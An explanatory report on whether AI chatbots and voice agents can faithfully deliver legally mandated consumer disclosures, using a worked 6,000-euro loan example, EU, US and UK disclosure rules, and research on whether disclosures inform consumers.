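# Can generative AI faithfully deliver legally required consumer disclosures?

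## How does a language model come to deliver a required disclosure?

A mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a business to give a consumer, usually before or during a transaction, such as the cost of a loan or the right to cancel an online order. For decades, businesses delivered this information on printed forms and web pages, or through call-centre staff reading a script. They now also talk to customers through large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can repeat a required statement word for word, reword it, answer questions about it or leave it out. The outcome depends a good deal on how the business has connected the model to its other systems.

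### Three everyday disclosures

Online purchases are the simplest case. The European Commission's *Consumer Rights Directive* page summarises the EU's common rules on what shoppers need to know before they buy and on their right to cancel. With some exceptions, they have fourteen days to withdraw, according to the European Parliament's summary of the same directive. Trading Standards, the British consumer-protection service, explained in 2014 that this period grows to a year if the seller has not clearly informed the customer of the right. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers must also offer a withdrawal button or link, according to EAS Project's guide for merchants, *EU Right of Withdrawal and the New Withdrawal Button Requirement*. A shop's chat assistant that closes a sale therefore has to make clear to the buyer that the right exists, how long it lasts and where to find the button.

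A debt collector's call requires more disclosure. The US rule, Regulation F, appears in *Communications in connection with debt collection* on the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In the first communication, the collector must disclose that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In each later communication, it must disclose that it is a debt collector. It must also tell the consumer who the creditor is, the current amount of the debt with interest, fees, payments and credits itemised, and the end date of a window of about 30 days for disputing the debt. The consumer must also be told that if they dispute the debt in writing before that date, the collector must stop collection until it has sent verification of the debt or a copy of a judgment.

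Under Regulation F, the collector can either send the details in a notice no later than five days after the first communication or give them all orally during that communication, at a volume and speed at which the consumer can hear and understand them. The regulation does not require a human voice, although separate US rules restrict calls with artificial voices.

The third case is a loan offer, which needs some arithmetic. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit contains a standard information form. Its first page always shows the lender's identity, the amount, the duration, the borrowing rate and the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of credit as a percentage, calculated by a method fixed in law. The directive also gives borrowers fourteen days to cancel and has applied since 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer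 credits*.

### A loan of 6,000 euros

Suppose a lender offers 6,000 euros at 0.8% a month, for the borrower to repay in 36 equal monthly instalments. The instalment M depends on the amount P, the monthly rate r and the number of months n:

M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

M = 6,000 × 0.008 / (1 − 1.008^−36) = 48 / 0.24938 = 192.48 euros

The first instalment contains 48 euros of interest (0.8% of 6,000) and pays off 144.48 euros of the loan. The interest falls each month as the debt shrinks, so the last instalment is nearly all repayment. Over three years the borrower pays 36 × 192.48, or about 6,929 euros, of which about 929 is interest.

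For the APR, the European Union directive sets the present value of what the borrower receives equal to the present value of what the borrower pays, and the APR is the yearly rate X at which the two sides match. Here the borrower receives one sum and makes 36 payments at intervals of a twelfth of a year:

6,000 = 192.48 / (1 + X)^(1/12) + 192.48 / (1 + X)^(2/12) + … + 192.48 / (1 + X)^(36/12)

The instalment formula already makes these two sides equal at 0.8% a month, so (1 + X)^(1/12) must equal 1.008. This gives X = 1.008^12 − 1 = 0.1003, an APR of 10.0%.

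It is easy to get a different percentage. Multiplying the monthly rate of 0.8% by twelve gives 9.6%, which is the APR for the same loan under US rules, whereas the European method compounds the monthly rate. Dividing the 929 euros of interest by 6,000 and then by three years gives 5.2%, which looks like an annual cost but badly understates it, because the borrower does not keep the full 6,000 euros for three years. These figures and the European APR all come from correct arithmetic on the same contract, but only the European APR belongs on the European form.

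The offer also includes a 25-euro late payment fee, which the APR excludes because its calculation assumes that the borrower pays on time. The borrower may withdraw within 14 days, but must then repay the principal and accrued interest within 30 days of sending notice. Someone who gets the money on the day of signing, withdraws on the 14th day and takes the full 30 days to repay will owe about 70 euros in interest.

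### What the model does

An LLM writes one token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) at a time. At each step the software computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. If the text so far is "The APR on this loan is", a model given only the monthly rate might put most of the probability on tokens that lead to 10.0 and a little on tokens that lead to 9.6, because multiplying by twelve is so common in its training text. The model would then usually write 10.0, but over many thousands of borrowers it would sometimes write 9.6.

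Businesses make a correct disclosure more likely by including source documents in the model's input, such as the contract, the price list or the bank's own help pages. Often a search step first selects the relevant passages. When the input contains the figure 10.0%, the probability that the model produces the right digits rises close to one. But the model still generates the digits rather than copying them, so it can get them wrong.

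The random draw is also why two borrowers who type the same question can get differently worded answers. A developer can remove most of this variation by setting the software to always take the most probable token, though small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can bring some of it back. Even with that setting, a longer chat before the question changes the probabilities.

A model can also make statements that have no basis in the source, which engineers call hallucinations. Given the loan contract, it might write that the borrower can withdraw within fourteen days at no cost. The sentence is fluent and resembles many shops' return policies, but withdrawing can cost the borrower up to 70 euros.

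Leading language models were once bad at arithmetic, but in late 2026 they can handle mathematics far harder than calculating an APR. Delivering disclosures is a different kind of test, because the model must give every required item correctly and on time in every conversation, even when a customer in a hurry asks for the short version.

### Four routes to the consumer

A business has three ways to get the loan terms to the borrower, and the borrower can add a fourth.

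The oldest method is to show fixed text that no software alters. Regulators encourage this by publishing model forms that businesses may copy. A US debt collector that uses the official notice gets a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for using an approved form. This incentive seems to work. In a National Consumer Law Center survey of consumer advocates (NCLC, 2022), most reported that collectors were generally using the model notice in their first communication.

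AI can be used alongside fixed text without changing it. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes a navigation aid that gets a Cincinnati bank's customers to what they need in fewer steps. A similar aid could lead a borrower to the official form. *은행 AI 상담, 전화·화면으로…'멀티모달 금융창구' 경쟁* (류, 2026) reports that Korean banks are combining phone calls with on-screen service, using generative assistants that follow a caller's question and bring up the screen needed for the task during the call. A bank with such a system could let the model talk and still show the required text, unchanged, on the customer's phone.

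A template is approved text with marked slots that software fills with data. For the loan, it could read "You will make 36 monthly payments of [amount]", with 192.48 euros filled in directly from the lender's accounts system. No model writes the sentence, so the wording stays as approved. The disclosure can still be wrong if the system holds last month's rate, or late if the software sends it after the borrower has agreed. Some designs combine this method with the next one and let a model choose among approved sentences.

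The third route is free generation, in which the model composes the text itself, with or without source documents. It has the greatest potential benefits and risks, and companies are using generative systems in conversations where free generation is tempting. Lenders have begun to use AI for parts of the loan workout, the process that follows late or missed payments. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), the work ranges from arranging payments under the lender's rules to helping borrowers choose a hardship programme. PYMNTS also notes that extending a car loan can add interest. If the 6,000 euro loan were spread over 48 months, the instalment would fall from 192.48 to about 151 euros, but a borrower told only about the smaller instalment would not know that the total would rise by about 320 euros.

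Nutun, a South African debt collector, runs a voice agent called Zoey, built from existing LLMs and the company's own collections data. Cline (2026) reports in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* that the agent verifies the customer's identity, then negotiates and concludes a payment arrangement with no human on the line, though it hands complex cases to staff. It made more than 1.8 million calls in the month before the article and collected almost 7 million rand. On the day of the company's presentation, Nutun's chief analytics officer expected about 90,000 call attempts and 230 hours of talk, an average of about nine seconds per attempt. Most attempts must therefore go unanswered or end almost at once, so anything the debtor has to hear needs to come in the opening words.

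Cline also reports that Nutun changed the agent's "harshness" about five months earlier. This improved the net result in parts of the portfolio but was less well received in others. The company adjusts how the agent talks according to what it collects, so any required statement has to be delivered intact in a conversation tuned for collection. The article gives many figures on money and calls but none on what debtors learned about their rights.

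Banks are deploying AI assistants at a similar scale. The Brazilian bank Itaú brought its conversational assistant to about 300,000 customers in a first phase and aims to reach all its customers by the end of 2026, according to *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), published by OpenAI, the bank's supplier.

Sometimes a person still speaks to the client, with a model assisting. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a tool that more than 18,000 of the bank's service staff use during calls. It summarises why the client is calling and suggests next steps, with guidance designed to arrive in under three seconds. The model may therefore decide what the employee brings up. The bank credits the tool with cutting nearly a minute from the average call, which could be a problem if the time saved included a required statement.

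On the fourth route, the consumer uses a model to interpret the disclosure, even though the business may have done everything right. A borrower receives the official form, finds it long, and pastes it into their own AI assistant, asking it to explain. Pizzolato (2026), in *Why Municipal Credit Union is developing its own chatbot*, reports that more consumers are turning to LLMs to help manage their finances, which is part of the reason the New York credit union wants its own chatbot.

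The consumer's AI assistant can also make the call. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. Businesses use AI agents on their service lines too, so one company's model can now read a required disclosure aloud to another company's model. The consumer then gets a summary, which may not mention the disclosure.

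The four routes can look identical to the consumer. All of them can be judged by fidelity, which is how closely the delivered disclosure matches what the law requires in wording, meaning, completeness, timing and prominence. Fidelity is low if a borrower sees only a careless summary of a perfect form. A loose paraphrase might be faithful, depending on whether the law prescribes the wording, the facts or the consumer's understanding.

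## What does the law fix: the words, the facts or the understanding?

Disclosure rules differ in how much they leave to the business. Under prescribed wording, the law dictates the words or the form, and the business reproduces them. Under prescribed content, the law lists the facts the consumer must receive, and the business chooses how to word them. Under an outcome standard, compliance depends on whether consumers can understand the communication. Some laws also entitle a consumer to an individual explanation, which the business cannot write in advance because it depends on that person's application or circumstances.

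Few statutes fit under just one of these headings. The papers for a single loan can contain a required phrase, several facts that can be worded freely and a reason specific to the borrower. A language model writing these papers must therefore copy some lines exactly but has considerable freedom in how it words others.

### Words and forms set by law

Regulation Z, which implements the US Truth in Lending Act, requires lenders to use certain terms by name, including "finance charge" (the cost of the credit in dollars), "annual percentage rate" and "total of payments". Lenders must also describe each term briefly, but the regulation gives only examples of the wording, such as "the cost of your credit as a yearly rate" for the annual percentage rate. A chatbot could therefore reword the descriptions. It would break the rule if it wrote "total interest" instead of "finance charge", even if the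 two amounts were the same.

The regulation also controls layout. The lender has to give these disclosures in writing, in a form the borrower can keep, before the borrower becomes bound. They have to be grouped together and kept apart from everything else. "Finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" have to stand out more than almost anything else in the group. Model forms show how to do this. They are optional for an ordinary personal loan, but the lender has to use the official forms for most home mortgages.

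Regulation Z even covers spoken answers. If a consumer asks what a fixed-length loan costs, the lender must state the annual percentage rate, and may add a monthly rate if it applies to the unpaid balance. For the 36-month loan in the previous section, a US lender's voice agent could say "9.6%" or "9.6%, which is 0.8% a month". An agent that gave only the instalment would break the rule, although the instalment is probably what the caller wanted to know.

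The model validation notice, the official form for US debt collectors, is also optional. Whichever version a collector uses, the tick-box replies at the foot of the notice are close to fixed text. The collector has to print replies such as "This is not my debt" and "The amount is wrong" in a set order, and in those or "substantially similar" words. This leaves a little room for paraphrase, but a friendlier reply such as "I have a question about this account" would not help someone who wants to dispute the debt.

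British law has prescribed more of the wording itself. Regulations made in 1983 under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 set out statements that a lender must copy into the default notice when a borrower falls behind, including one about asking a court for more time to pay. The lender must also fill in a standard form, the Pre-Contract Credit Information, before the contract is made. Both duties remain in force in December 2026, although the government has decided to replace them.

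### Facts in the business's own words

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive mainly prescribes a list of facts. Before a consumer buys at a distance, the trader must provide these facts in plain and intelligible language, including the product's main characteristics, the trader's identity, the total price and the conditions for withdrawing. The directive also supplies optional model instructions on withdrawal. Where space or time is short, as on a small screen or in a phone call, the trader can first give a core set of facts that includes the price and the right to withdraw, and supply the rest another way. So a chat assistant's brief answer can comply if it contains the right facts.

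The directive sets wording for two buttons but allows unambiguous equivalents. Its wording for the button that places a paid order is "order with obligation to pay", and for the withdrawal button it is "withdraw from contract here". In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a German case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the order button count, so a clear explanation beside it cannot make up for a vague label. A shop that lets a model rewrite its checkout page in a friendlier tone would do well to exclude both buttons.

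The trader must also confirm the contract on a "durable medium", meaning something that lets the consumer store the information, consult it later and reproduce it unchanged. Paper and email qualify. In *Content Services* (2012), the Court of Justice decided that a link to the trader's website did not qualify, because the trader could change the page. By the same reasoning, a chat window is a poor place for the only copy if the trader can edit or delete its history.

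The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive lists the facts lenders must disclose and requires them to use a standard form, with any extra information in a separate document. The form sets the headings, but lenders write many of the entries under them. If the borrower gets the form less than a day before signing, the lender must follow up one to seven days after the contract is made with a reminder of the right to withdraw. Like all directives, it applies to lenders through national laws.

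US debt collectors have a shorter list of facts to give when they identify themselves. Regulation F does not prescribe a sentence for this, though collectors often recite one. It does require them to make the disclosure in the language they use for the rest of the communication, and any translation has to be complete and accurate. A multilingual voice agent that switches to Spanish halfway through its opening therefore has to switch the disclosure too.

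### Understanding as the test

The UK's Consumer Duty is the clearest outcome standard in consumer finance. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), brought it into force in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. Firms have to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their communications must give customers the information they need, at the right time and in a way the intended customers are likely to understand, so that they can make properly informed decisions. Firms are also expected to test communications where appropriate.

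The words "likely to understand" in the FCA's rule stop short of a duty to make every borrower understand, which would be close to impossible to meet. But a firm still cannot defend an incomprehensible letter by pointing out that it contains all the required facts. The law firm Shoosmiths reads the Duty more strictly in *Why simplify?*, arguing that documents have to be clear for every one of the roughly 48% of UK adults who had credit or a loan in May 2024, and that regulators expect proof that customers truly understand.

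Shoosmiths also describes a conflict between the two kinds of rule. Credit documents have to state the APR, but a borrower can't use it to answer "What will this cost me?" That is true of the example loan, where the borrower needs to see the 929 euros of interest. But the borrower also needs the 10.0% APR to compare this loan with one of a different size or length, so a firm that dropped it to improve understanding would damage comparability, the consumer's ability to tell which offer is better. A lender can state both the interest and the APR, and for now a British lender has to satisfy both sets of rules.

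### How far the UK has moved away from prescribed text

The UK has decided to overhaul its consumer credit disclosure rules but has so far changed fairly little. Under HM Treasury's *Policy statement on reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026), Parliament will repeal most of the act's information requirements, covering pre-contract information, agreements, statements, and arrears and default notices. The FCA will then decide what to put in its own rulebook, and HM Treasury does not want it to copy the old requirements across. The government also said in *Consumer Credit Act reformed to protect consumers and support modern finance* that consumer testing would inform the new rules.

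The repeal is in a bill that has not yet become law. A minister told the House of Lords that Clause 1 and Schedule 1 repeal large parts of what remains of the act, according to Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*. The Lords finished with the bill in September 2026, and MPs were still publishing amendments to it on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

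The replacement rules are further off. The FCA's *Our response to the Treasury’s policy statement on Consumer Credit Act reform* commits the regulator to a consultation underpinned by the Consumer Duty but gives no timetable. In August, TLT's *Consumer Credit Act 1974 (CCA) reform* (2026) reported that firms were waiting for both the transitional rules and the new FCA rules, and that the law firm expected neither for some time. During the transition, firms must keep applying the current law. KPMG's *Consumer Credit Act reforms* points to the FCA's new regime for investment products, which moves away from set templates, as a guide to the approach the regulator may take.

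According to Business Quarter's *FCA simplifies rules for consumer credit advertising* (2026), the FCA removed several wording requirements with effect from 23 November 2026. For example, a lender that offers the same 10.0% to everyone who responds to an advertisement can now call the figure an APR without adding the word "representative". If the rate varies between customers, the rules on representative APRs still apply. So a model drafting the advertisement would need to know how the lender prices its loans to choose the correct wording.

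The case for repeal is that the present text communicates badly. HM Treasury cites findings that one adult in seven reads at or below the level expected of a 9- to 11-year-old, and that understanding credit card providers' materials required a reading age of 11 to over 20. Lenders told it that compulsory default notices frighten people who would be better off getting in touch, and that rigid formats hinder the use of digital channels. Islamic finance providers object that the required terminology refers to interest, which their products cannot involve.

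Most of the resistance comes from people who help borrowers. Some respondents wanted to keep set wording and core content so that consumers could compare products. Some debt advisers prefer common terminology because it makes guidance easier. This is plausible, because an adviser on the phone can tell any caller which heading to look for. A few lawyers expected inconsistent practice. HM Treasury accepts that prescriptive rules may be easier for small firms to follow, but does not think this outweighs the confusion.

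Some businesses, such as employers who hire out bicycles to staff under Cycle to Work schemes, must follow the act but do not need FCA authorisation. When the act's information requirements end, no FCA rule will replace them for these businesses, though other consumer law will still apply.

A British lender that wanted a model to write its default notices freely would therefore be planning for rules that do not exist yet. The direction of reform suits such a lender, since the government's stated reasons for the change include tailored information and better use of technology.

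### Explanations owed to one person

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must give either the specific reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or that their score was too low.

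The official commentary to Regulation B also requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. Given an application with a modest income and a short credit history, a language model can easily write that the income was insufficient when the scoring system turned the applicant down for the short history. Nobody could tell from reading the letter that it was wrong, so the model needs the actual reasons as input. The same letter must also contain a notice about discrimination in words substantially similar to the regulation's.

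EU law requires an explanation earlier, before the contract. Under the 2023 credit directive, the lender must provide adequate explanations, free of charge, so that the consumer can judge whether the loan fits their needs and financial situation. These cover the pre-contract information, the essential characteristics of the loan and its specific effects on the consumer, including what happens after a missed payment. A form can't do all of this, because a borrower with irregular income needs to hear about the late fee more than one with a steady salary does.

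A companion directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance, which has applied since 19 June 2026, imposes a similar duty to explain. If the trader uses online tools, including chatbots, the consumer has the right to deal with a person before the contract is concluded, and in justified cases afterwards, in the same language as the pre-contract information. A chatbot may therefore give the explanation, but the trader must also make a person available.

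It is less clear that this right covers an ordinary consumer loan. The distance rules appear to give way where a more specific EU law has its own rules on explanations, as the credit directive does. That directive gives borrowers a narrower right to human intervention, which applies when the lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. The borrower can then ask for an explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review.

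### The disclosure that only a bot owes

Chatbots increasingly have to be identified as chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. This doesn't apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider may not be the bank whose name is on the chat window.

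The American rule depends on the state. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the state laws, which differ enough to change what a script has to contain. Maine's is the broadest. It covers any trade or commerce with a consumer and applies whenever a bot might mislead people into thinking it is human, even if it misled nobody. New Jersey requires disclosure at the start, but only in the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate, so a lender would have to ask whether a loan counts as merchandise. In Utah, an ordinary seller has to disclose the use of generative AI only if the consumer asks, but members of regulated professions have to do so unprompted at the start of any high-risk interaction.

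DLA Piper describes California's law as applying only where someone uses a bot with intent to mislead people about its identity in order to deceive them and encourage a purchase. The law also covers only platforms with at least ten million monthly US visitors, according to Wiley's *AI Chatbots* (2025). That threshold would exclude most lenders' own websites.

Colorado's AI Act is harder to classify. Wiley's *AI Chatbots* interprets the act's disclosure duty as covering any AI system intended to interact with consumers, while DLA Piper limits it to high-risk matters such as lending. As of November 2025, the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after an earlier postponement, and it is safer not to count it among the settled laws.

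Besides the state laws, there is a general federal ban on deceptive practices. DLA Piper explains that it can require disclosure when consumers wouldn't expect a bot and its presence would probably affect what they do. In Maine, a debt-collection agent like Zoey would have to say in the opening seconds of a call that it collects debts and that it is not a person.

### Six lines of fidelity

These rules make it possible to say more exactly what fidelity means. A disclosure can succeed or fail along six lines:

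- Exact words: the text, term or form is the one the law sets.
- Same meaning: the consumer would take from it the same facts, figures and rights as from the law or the contract.
- Completeness: every required item reaches the consumer.
- Timing: it arrives when the law says, which usually means before the decision.
- Prominence: the consumer is likely to notice it among everything else on the page or in the call.
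- A copy to keep: the consumer can consult it later, unchanged.

A disclosure can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, an official form reproduced word for word but delivered the day after signing has the right wording but arrives too late.

| Kind of rule | Exact words | Same meaning | Completeness | Timing | Prominence | Copy to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed wording: Truth in Lending, UK default notices | Yes, for set terms or statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
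| Prescribed content: EU purchase and credit rules | Only for buttons and form headings | Yes | Yes | Before the contract | Yes, for key facts | Yes |
| Prescribed content: US collector's identity | No | Yes | Yes | In every communication | No set format | No |
| Outcome standard: UK Consumer Duty | No | Yes | What the customer needs to decide | In time to decide | Enough for the customer to understand | Not in every case |
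| Individual explanation: US refusal of credit | Only the notice on discrimination | Yes, and true of this applicant | Principal reasons | Usually within 30 days | No set format | Yes, normally |
| Individual explanation: EU credit | No | Yes | Features and effects of the loan | Before the contract | No set format | Not for the explanation itself |
| Bot identity | Usually no | Yes | One fact | At the start, or on request in Utah | Yes, in most laws | No |

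Keeping the same meaning is the only requirement that every rule in the table clearly imposes. Even the rules that leave the wording entirely to the business do not let it misstate the facts.

### The 36-month loan, line by line

Suppose a hurried borrower asks the lender's chatbot about the 6,000 euro loan, and it replies, "You'd pay 192.48 euros a month for three years, and you can pull out within 14 days." The instalment is right and the sentence is easy to follow.

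The EU credit directive does not forbid the chatbot from writing this reply, but it also requires the standard form, which the reply cannot replace. The phrase "pull out" does not convey that a borrower who withdraws must repay the money, and someone who has already spent it may have no practical way to do so. The reply also omits the 10.0% APR, the 6,929 euros payable in total and the 25-euro late fee, among other things.

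The timing is good because the borrower has not yet agreed. But if they received the form at lunchtime and sign that afternoon, the lender must remind them within a week that they can withdraw. Prominence is poor because the screen shows only the monthly cost, which looks smallest. If the chat disappears when the borrower closes the app, they have no copy.

If the lender sends the completed form in good time, most of these faults disappear. The reply can then serve as the first part of the adequate explanation, which must still cover how a late payment would affect this borrower. The remaining fault is "pull out", because a borrower can rely on a misleading summary even when the form is correct.

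In the United States, the written disclosure for the same loan in dollars would have to show a "finance charge" of $929.28 and an "annual percentage rate" of 9.6%, using those terms. Regulation Z allows an error of up to an eighth of a percentage point in the rate on a regular loan like this one. The European figure of 10.0% is about 0.4 points higher, so a chatbot that gave it to an American borrower would be outside the tolerance.

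In Britain, the lender must still give the borrower the Pre-Contract Credit Information on the set form. Under the Consumer Duty, it must also consider whether its customers are likely to understand what they are agreeing to, and many of them may read only the chatbot's one-line reply.

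## Do mandated disclosures ever inform consumers?

Disclosure law is based on the prediction that borrowers who are told the APR, the total cost and their right to withdraw will choose better than those who are not. Researchers have tested this for decades, mostly on paper forms, and found that disclosures help less than the number of disclosure laws would suggest.

"Informing" consumers can mean four things. People may notice a disclosure, understand it, or choose differently because of it. Sellers may also improve their offers because the disclosure exposes them, which can help even customers who never read it. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and much of the disagreement comes from treating a result for one as if it applied to all four.

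### The case against disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the best-known critique, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed the research on whether mandated disclosures work and concluded that they chronically fail. They also searched the statutes of three US states and found several hundred that require disclosures from sellers as varied as pawnbrokers, dog breeders and art dealers.

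They give several explanations. People do not read disclosures because the facts and the language are complex, and most people have little interest in the former and little understanding of the latter. Those who do read them often misunderstand them. They say most American consumers think the disclosed rate applies to the original loan, when it applies to a balance that shrinks with every payment, so these consumers expect finance charges about twice as high as the real ones. A borrower making this mistake with the 6,000 euro loan would expect to pay 10% of 6,000 euros every year, or 1,800 euros in all, when the real interest is 929 euros.

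Many people would also rather not decide, though the evidence for this is mostly medical. Patients often prefer to leave treatment decisions to someone else, especially if they are older or sicker, and many have made up their minds before the doctor asks for consent.

There are also too many disclosures. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes the overload of information within one form from the accumulation of forms over a day or a year. He calls the current mortgage forms from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, admirably improved. But a borrower closing a mortgage gets at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total. Each page a lawmaker adds takes attention away from the others.

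These obstacles compound. If half of borrowers notice a warning, half of those understand it and a fifth of those act on it, 5% of borrowers benefit, even though no single step fails badly. Failures can also compound before the consumer sees anything, because legislators have to pick the right facts and businesses have to interpret the rule and carry it out.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think better drafting will make mandated disclosure work. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that regulators have tried summaries, boxes, charts and scores for decades, and that if disclosure could work, it would be working by now. They add that nothing necessarily needs to replace something that does not work. The inference from past failure is the weakest step in their argument. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017) point out in *Are Information Disclosures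 Effective?* that lawmakers often impose and amend disclosure rules without evidence, so the decades of failure may partly reflect a lack of checking.

Their argument is narrower than the title suggests. They criticize standard disclosure, meaning pre-packaged information that a lawmaker has chosen for everyone, but do not claim that information never helps people decide. Their argument therefore only partly applies to the individual explanations that EU credit law requires, or to a chatbot's answer to a borrower's own question.

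But some of their evidence also bears on explanations. In one health study, researchers mailed people information about how insurers paid doctors, then phoned them, repeated the points and quizzed them until they had learned as much as they were going to. Their knowledge rose a great deal, yet most participants still could not answer more than half of the questions, even after more teaching than most customers would accept from a bank.

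### What the defenders say

In *TMI?*, a review of the professors' 2014 book, Bubb accepts that they are right about disclosures meant to improve careful deliberation. But some disclosures only aim to push beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, using people's quick intuitions, and these can work even if nobody studies them. A warning could make someone hesitate before borrowing even if they could not explain what it said. In the example above, that would remove the middle step from the multiplication.

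Bubb also rejects the conclusion that mandated disclosure should be abandoned. He compares that conclusion to the mistake that enthusiasts for "nudges" make when they presume against any rule that limits choice. He wants regulators to test each disclosure and keep those that work.

A scholar replying in The Regulatory Review complains that the two professors selected failures and left out apparent successes such as Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient products, and fuel-economy figures for cars. The complaint about selection is fair, but the reply gives no measurements showing that either example worked. The reply also cites tax returns and driving licences, which are weaker examples still because they inform governments rather than consumers.

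The same scholar makes two better points. Much of the text that nobody reads, such as Apple's long iTunes terms, consists of clauses that private lawyers wrote to protect a company, so it is weak evidence about the disclosures that governments require. A duty to disclose can also affect the business itself by making managers review what they are about to publish.

Defenders also point to intermediaries, such as comparison sites and advisers, who can read difficult disclosures and summarize them for consumers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that a good intermediary is a substitute for mandated disclosure and does not need the mandate to do its job. That depends on whether the intermediary can get the facts some other way. A comparison site can look up advertised prices, but it cannot inspect restaurant kitchens, so it needs disclosed inspection results to report on hygiene.

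### Do people notice?

The clearest evidence on attention concerns software licences. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small portion. In an early version of the study, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, the median reader spent 29 seconds on the licence page. The licences averaged over 2,000 words, and a person can read fewer than 150 words in that time.

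The study tested the informed-minority hypothesis, a popular argument against regulating small print. The hypothesis holds that a few careful buyers are enough to keep terms fair for everyone, because sellers compete for their business. One or two buyers in 1,000 seem too few to be worth competing for.

It is less clear how far this carries over to loans, because the sellers wrote these licences and placed them behind a link, whereas a lender has to make the APR stand out in papers that the borrower signs. But people who sign still miss a lot. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) surveyed 185 payday borrowers by phone, all of whom had recently taken a small loan to last until their next payday, on forms that stated the APR. About half said they did not know the APR of a typical payday loan in their area. Of those who gave a figure,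 many put it at around 15%, which is roughly the fee for a single pay period. The real APR is usually well over 400%.

Credit cards show the same pattern. Seira and colleagues surveyed Mexican cardholders who were paying about 44% annual interest. Only 3% claimed to know their exact rate, though it was on their monthly statement.

The way a disclosure is delivered can also keep consumers from seeing it, even when the law has made it prominent. US law requires a repayment warning on monthly card statements, but Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and colleagues (2015) note in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* that people who bank online rarely open the statement. A chatbot could do better at getting the warning seen, since it can put the required sentence in the conversation the customer is already reading.

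### Do readers understand?

In comprehension tests, researchers give people a form and ask questions about it, which removes the problem of getting them to pay attention. The quality of the form then greatly affects how well they understand it.

For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), staff economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first interviewed 36 people who had taken out a mortgage within the previous four months and had brought their own loan papers. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they believed, or that contained penalties for early repayment they did not know about. Some appeared to find this out during the interview.

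The economists then tested 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places around the country. Half received the forms then required by law, in a slightly improved version that many lenders used. The other half received a three-page prototype that the economists had designed from scratch, with the key costs summarized on its first page. Everyone looked at two invented loans and answered up to 25 questions with the forms in front of them.

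People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the current forms and 80% with the prototype. With the current forms, many missed basic facts: 51% could not identify the loan amount, and 74% did not realise that the loan included substantial charges for optional insurance. With the prototype, those shares fell to 13% and 30%.

The gain was larger for complicated loans (22 percentage points) than for simple ones (16), and about equal for borrowers with good and poor credit. So this form helps more than just sophisticated borrowers, at least among people who look at it, contrary to the common view of disclosure.

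But 30% of readers missed the balloon payment, a large lump sum due at the end of one of the loans, even though the prototype highlighted it. The same share missed it with the old forms. A family that cannot make such a payment can lose its house. With the prototype, 24% of people could not tell which of two loans was cheaper, down from 37%, which is a modest improvement.

Borrowers waited a long time for anything like the prototype. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Congress told two agencies in 1996 to propose a single form to replace the two required by separate laws from 1968 and 1974. The agencies concluded that they needed new legislation to do it. In 2010 Congress gave the job to the CFPB, and its combined forms came into use in 2015.

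The CFPB tested its designs on consumers, and even Ben-Shahar concedes that they scored well in the lab. FTC staff called the drafts simpler and less technical than the old forms and thought they would probably improve the information consumers received. *FTC Calls for More Testing on Consumer Disclosure Rule* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2012) reports that the agency still wanted more consumer testing before the CFPB settled the final version. Ben-Shahar objects to the forms because a borrower at a real closing has 49 other documents to get through, not because people can't understand them.

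More explanation is not always better, even for people who are paying attention. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment in which the FCA tested several ways of explaining credit decisions that an algorithm had helped to make. It compared how well each explanation helped people judge whether a decision was wrong. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, and others because its logic was flawed.

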